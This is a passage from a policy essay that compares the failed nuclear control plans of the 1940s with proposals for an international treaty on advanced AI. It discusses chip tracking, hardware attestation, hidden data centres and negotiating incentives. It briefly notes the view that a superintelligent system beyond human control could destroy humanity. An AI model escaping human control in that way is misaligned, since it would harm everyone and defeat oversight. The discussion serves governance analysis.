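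In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the end of September. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The accord involves no foreign inspectors, and each company hires its own outside auditor.

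On 3 December, US administration officials and the companies that signed the AI accord set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

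## What the nuclear record implies for controlling AI

The White House accord lets each AI company hire its own auditor, but a treaty covering all advanced AI would need inspectors whom rival governments trusted. The treaty's negotiators would face many of the problems that defeated nuclear control. The order of steps may be easier to settle for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, but hidden stocks and the secrets inspectors might learn look harder to deal with.

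### Unequal parties

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept the world's only atomic bombs until the controls worked. In a 2025 RAND Corporation study, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected this as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz (2025) reports their argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI.

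Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In their view, that treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from preventing other countries from getting the bomb. But the treaty also locked in an advantage, since five states kept their nuclear weapons while the other members gave up the right to build any. Most countries joined anyway, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. A weaker state may accept a lasting disadvantage if it gets enough in return, but a state that expects to catch up, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, has much less reason to.

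China's position is closer to that of the Soviet Union. Forethought's plan repeats the fault that Boudreaux and colleagues describe, because it has an American majority and doesn't include China as a founder. The MIRI draft repeats it to a much lesser degree, because American and Chinese companies would stop large-scale training at the same time, when China is perhaps six months behind.

How much such a gap matters depends on how AI gives a country power. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value is continuous, with no comparable line between having it and lacking it. On that view, being six months behind would put China at a much smaller disadvantage than the Soviet Union faced without the bomb. If a small lead in AI can grow into a permanent one,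 a freeze would even favour China, since it would stop the United States from pulling away. Daley points out that the likely loser of such a race might welcome monitoring, while the leader would have no incentive to take part. The leader may therefore be the one that refuses controls on AI, whereas in 1946 the United States proposed nuclear controls while it led and the Soviet Union refused them.

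The order of steps should be easier to settle than it was in 1946. A state that has dismantled its bombs needs months or years to rebuild them, but one that has switched off its chips can switch them back on within days if the other side cheats. The same speed would help a state that wanted to break the agreement. The two sides could also put chips under inspection in proportion to their stocks. Suppose one has 5 million chips and the other has 1 million. If each puts 200,000 under inspection at every stage, the smaller side has none left outside after five stages, while the larger still has 4 million. If each instead puts in a fifth of its original stock at every stage, both finish after five stages, and the ratio of their uninspected chips stays at five to one until then.

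Disclosure would still hurt China more than the United States. The MIRI draft requires a register of chips, and China's would reveal how many it had obtained despite American export controls. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States could use the figures to tighten those controls. Wallace raised much the same objection in 1946 to the survey of Soviet uranium.

### Secrets in the same data centre

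The same large group of AI chips may train a commercial model in the morning and analyse satellite photographs for an intelligence agency in the afternoon. Daley writes that monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing, to check that no training run exceeded a limit. The answers would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites its military depends on, and how a leading company organises its most valuable work.

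Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how many other activities depend on it. A missile silo is easy to identify. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Military and civilian nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, but they serve few purposes, so inspectors at a power station learn little about the host's army. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and many other activities depend on it. By this reasoning, states would need intrusive inspection to control AI and would have unusually good reasons to refuse it. Daley places AI computing somewhere between the silo and the fermenter, because a cluster of thousands of chips is at least large and visible.

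Better monitoring technology can make agreements easier or harder. Vaynman's article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* separates what a state can observe without permission from what it can observe only with its rival's consent. Better satellites make agreements easier, because their owner would collect the same information without an agreement. Better sensors inside a rival's building may make agreements harder, because the rival will worry about what else they record. The inspecting state can offer to prove that its sensors collect only the permitted data, but it may then have to reveal how they work.

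Daley thinks AI could make this problem self-reinforcing. Software that can spot a forbidden training run in electricity and network records can also work out a laboratory's research schedule from them, and a rival can store the records until it has better software. The inspected state therefore hands over less. The other side becomes less sure of compliance, its domestic critics demand more access, and the inspected state grows more suspicious. Daley proposes testing in advance how much each monitoring method leaks, limiting how long monitors keep the data, and letting the inspected state audit them. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that such protections would hold against a hostile government.

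### What outsiders can see

This problem matters less if states have less need for inspectors. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how small a data centre can be before outsiders stop noticing it. The table gives some of their findings for sites with different numbers of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100.

| Chips | Power use | Cooling equipment visible outside | Sites with similar power use |
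|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial electricity customers |

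In one test of satellite images, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them, but cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

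Sales records help trace the chips themselves. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, the same share as the missing plutonium in the earlier example.

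New chips are easier to follow because so few factories can make them. A chip could also help prove where it is by answering a coded challenge from a trusted server, which times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks of location, user and use that the American government could introduce within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed these for export controls but think they could also help monitor an international agreement. But a chip that never replies may be broken, switched off or hidden, so inspectors would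 still have to check in person.

### What a chip could prove

Attestation lets a chip report on its own work. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that it is running approved software, and it later uses the key to sign a statement about what it did. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip. In principle, a company could use this to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP without showing anyone the model or its data.

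The H100 already has such keys, and counters that record its operations, but Ansari explains why these are not enough for a treaty. Engineers built the counters to find faults, so an owner can access them through the chip's control software. The chip's protected mode did not cover jobs that run on several chips, while the largest training runs use thousands. A government that holds the chip can also attack it physically in its own laboratory, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protected area in Intel's processors.

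The hardware mechanisms that a treaty would need most are among the least developed of the 20 in Ansari's survey. They include tamper-resistant meters for counting operations, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and built-in off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to install widely enough.

Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce reliance on the hardware. They are a mathematical way for one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer would first publish a coded fingerprint of its data and model, so that it could not later change either unnoticed. It would then prove that the training followed the declared steps. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can prove each step separately and combine the proofs into one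 certificate for the whole run.

These proofs take a lot of computation to produce. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a developer trained a model is much harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer, and researchers are still trying to get beyond toy examples. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also describes a kind of proof that does not take more computation when training is longer, but it certifies only how well a model scores on examples that an auditor chooses. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out a proof of a language model's score that an auditor can check without repeating the computation. But verifying a treaty that limits compute requires knowing how much the developer used, which a test score does not show.

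Another approach is to monitor the cables between the chips instead of the chips themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would copy a cluster's network traffic so that inspectors could later compare it with the work the owner declared. Neither China nor the United States would then have to trust the other's chips. The device is still a schematic design.

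Inspectors could also look for the patterns that training leaves in power and network use. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but on systems whose owners were not trying to deceive it. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 data centres were training in secret, and the software misclassified 5 per cent of both these and the rest, it would flag nine or ten violators and about 50 innocent sites. Inspectors would have to visit all the flagged sites, and at most of these sites they would learn secrets without finding a violation.

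All these methods except location checks can show that a declared data centre did what its owner claimed, but not that the owner has no others. The British found the same weakness in Gromyko's proposals in 1947.

### A thousand hidden chips

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses a systemic risk. A thousand hidden H100 chips would reach that level in about 290 days, and 10,000 would reach it in about 29. These figures assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Its theoretical maximum is about 10¹⁵, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data.

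The larger cluster is easier to see, but monitors have only a month to find it. Suppose, using invented figures, that they have a 50 per cent chance of finding the larger cluster in any month and a 10 per cent chance of finding the smaller one. They would catch the larger before it finished about 49 per cent of the time and the smaller about 64 per cent. A slow secret project can therefore be riskier for the cheat than a fast one, even if it is much better hidden.

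Better algorithms remove this advantage. The table applies the threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years of progress | FLOP for the same ability | Time with 1,000 chips | Time with 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 96 days | 10 days | 333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 32 days | 3 days | 111 |
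| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 11 days | 1 day | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4 days | 9 hours | 12 |

After two years, the monitors' chance of catching the smaller cluster in time falls from 64 to about 11 per cent. A patient cheat could instead use about 110 chips, which would nearly fit in a shipping container. After four years, 12 chips would be enough, fewer than the 16 that the MIRI draft lets people own without registration. A simple bomb, by contrast, still requires roughly six kilograms of plutonium.

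Limits on research, like those in the MIRI draft, might slow this progress. If those limits failed, the case for copying nuclear controls would weaken. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks such controls may suit AI that is very dangerous, takes substantial resources to build and use, and depends on physical equipment that others can monitor. AI that someone can train on a dozen chips would no longer fit this description.

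A cheat could also divide the chips among several sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore predicts that tracking chips will be more reliable than searching for data centres. Mauricio Baker and colleagues add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a very scattered project would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might report it.

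Hidden chips have some weaknesses that hidden plutonium does not. They use electricity and give off heat while they work, and they wear out within years. The danger from a secret AI model also depends on what other countries are doing, as it did with 16 hidden bombs. If they keep developing AI, a secret model at today's level may soon be far behind theirs. But under a complete halt, a secret model only slightly better than existing ones could be the most capable in the world.

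Finished models are even harder to control. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original unchanged. Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, since nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium. Inspectors could watch a company delete a model and still not know how many copies remained.

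Anyone with a copy of the model would still need chips to run it. About ten H100s have enough memory to hold it, but running thousands of copies at once would take a large data centre that others might find. Controls on chips could therefore limit how widely someone used a stolen or hidden model, but could hardly prevent all use. Daley wants monitors to detect a violation during training, because afterwards the developer may already have copied the model.

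### Governments that prefer to race

Even perfect verification would not persuade a government that wants to win the AI race to accept limits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, argued that American and Chinese goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds, so their competition over technology is a competition over political power. If that is correct, a treaty on AI would not remove the reason for the race. Bull made the same point about arms agreements in 1961.

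Other statements suggest more room for agreement. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice-President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* quotes him to show why verification matters. Inspection could help a government that would stop if its rival did, but not one that would go on regardless, as Trump's rejection of global rules in Shenzhen suggests he might.

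Whether a government races to build AI or agrees to halt may depend mainly on how dangerous it thinks AI is to the country that builds it. Suppose a government scores winning the race at 10, losing at minus 10 and an agreed halt at 3. If it thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 6 and it will refuse to halt. But if it also thinks the race could end in a catastrophe for everyone, scored at minus 100, it does better to accept the halt once it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 3 per cent. The scores are invented to illustrate how a government that expects to win could still want a treaty.

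International control of AI could be easier than control of the atomic bomb in one respect. A bomb endangers the country that builds it mainly through war, but a company that loses control of a very capable AI system could harm its own country first. This would help only if governments believed it. In 1946 they knew what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks of AI are more subtle, depend more on theory and can sound far-fetched.

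### The case for smaller agreements

The Cold War record suggests that comprehensive treaties are unlikely to succeed. The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on Antarctica, atmospheric tests and missile launchers, but their proposals to abolish whole arsenals failed. Pursuing a comprehensive treaty can also delay narrower agreements that are attainable. In 1957 the West made a halt in nuclear tests conditional on a larger package, and even a partial test ban took another six years.

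A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI development is spread over tens of companies and countries, so the article recommends norms for responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock the technology down. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that an agency with a limited task, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, may be far more feasible than a single international monopoly.

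Daley describes a possible partial measure in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Each could still train as many models as it liked. Each would get some warning of what the other was building. A hidden run would be less dangerous than under a ban, because the other side would still have advanced AI of its own.

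The objection is that partial measures worked but left most of the danger in place. Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty than before it, and the INF Treaty left them with thousands of warheads. This was tolerable because deterrence made each government afraid to use its weapons. MIRI and its supporters believe that one superintelligent system beyond human control could destroy humanity, and such a system would not fear retaliation. If they are right, advance notice of a training run helps little unless someone then stops the run. If the main dangers are misuse, smaller accidents and misreading a rival's intentions, Daley's arrangement would deal with a good part of them. Nuclear history cannot settle which view of AI is correct.

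Smaller agreements could also make a larger one easier to reach. Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Governments later built many of their ideas into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs the same kind of shared testing, but in less than twenty years. Governments could start this work now without first agreeing on whether to limit AI, which would avoid the kind of link to a broader agreement that delayed the test ban.

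### How much one case can show

Supporters of a comprehensive treaty can answer that a single failure, under Stalin and at the start of the Cold War, proves little about other rivals and another technology. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the events of 1945 and 1946 are roughly one observation, and that a large enough shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend learning more from how officials reasoned and bargained than from the outcome itself. They suggest that international control might have been possible if, for example, Stalin had died in 1945 or both nuclear and conventional forces had been balanced. Because the failure had so many causes, it is weak evidence about a case in which several of them are absent.

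Hatz finds that the comparison with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use it to describe rivalry, to learn which approaches failed, and to make ambitious proposals respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including giving the world's most powerful weapon to an international body. In 1946 the American government proposed something at least as radical as international control of AI, which makes it hard to call such control unthinkable.

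Comprehensive schemes failed again, however, in 1955 and 1960, after Stalin had died and the American nuclear monopoly had ended. The same two rivals took part each time and remembered the earlier talks, so the failures were not independent of one another. But disputes over staging and inspection returned under different leaders and a different military balance, which suggests that they did not depend on Stalin alone.

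Governments may also discuss a radical proposal without being willing to support it once it requires sacrifices. Truman would not set a date for giving up the bombs, and Zaidi and Dafoe found that Baruch and his team were committed only to a deal that required no substantial American compromise. The online essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, which tells the story as a parallel to a pause in AI, instead describes an American president who listens to the scientists and a fearful rival who rejects his plan.

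Ambitious proposals can also make violence more respectable. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to attack Soviet atomic plants with atomic bombs unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Some proposals for AI contain milder versions of this threat. The MIRI draft would let members disrupt dangerous projects in countries outside the agreement, and Hatz describes a strategy in which rivals deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it.

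The table shows why the nuclear case is an imperfect guide in both directions. It combines several of Zaidi and Dafoe's contrasts with the points about model weights, chips and loss of control.

| | Nuclear weapons in the late 1940s | Advanced AI | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies | Harder, because more organisations have secrets to protect |
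| Civilian use | Mostly a future prospect | Already common across the economy | Harder, because limits cost more |
| Finished product | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model | Harder |
| Evidence of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Largely forecasts and theory | Harder |
| Value of further progress | Levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit | Harder |
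| Danger to the developer | Mainly through war | Also through loss of control | Easier, if governments believe it |
| Key ingredient | Uranium, which proved to be widespread | Chips from very few manufacturers | Easier, while this lasts |

Zaidi and Dafoe also thought in 2021 that today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests were less completely opposed. The National Institute for Public Policy takes a different view of American and Chinese goals.

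### Surviving without control

On the most hopeful reading, the world managed without comprehensive control of nuclear weapons and may manage without it for AI. In 1946 Baruch presented international control as a choice between "the quick and the dead". His plan failed and the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Governments learned to protect their nuclear forces, set up hotlines and limit the most dangerous activities one at a time. They may have even more time to adapt to AI if its abilities grow gradually and smaller accidents provide warnings.

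This record owes something to luck. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training program. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one.

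The absence of nuclear war so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the annual chance of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 had been 1 per cent, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for 77 years. If the annual chance had been 0.1 per cent, that figure would have been 93 per cent. Someone who first thought the two annual rates equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance that the rate was 1 per cent.

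Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record, so anyone who can study it will find that humanity survived. The bias is only partial for nuclear weapons, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could report that deterrence had failed, but it would be complete for an AI disaster that killed everyone.

Nuclear diplomacy was slow, too. Seventeen years passed between Baruch's speech and the first treaty against nuclear tests, and another nine before SALT I. Ansari, writing in April 2026, cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, quadrupling each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute behind the best systems grows twelvefold a year, or 144-fold over two years of negotiation. Governments probably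 cannot count on having seventeen years to reach an agreement, although abilities do not rise in proportion to compute and growth may slow as electricity, chips or money run short.

The Cuban missile crisis helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to sign the 1963 test ban treaty, and an AI accident might have a similar effect. In 1963, though, they already had instruments that could detect tests in the atmosphere. Tamper-resistant meters for AI chips could take five and a half to eight years to develop and install, so governments that wait for an accident before starting would probably have to negotiate without them.
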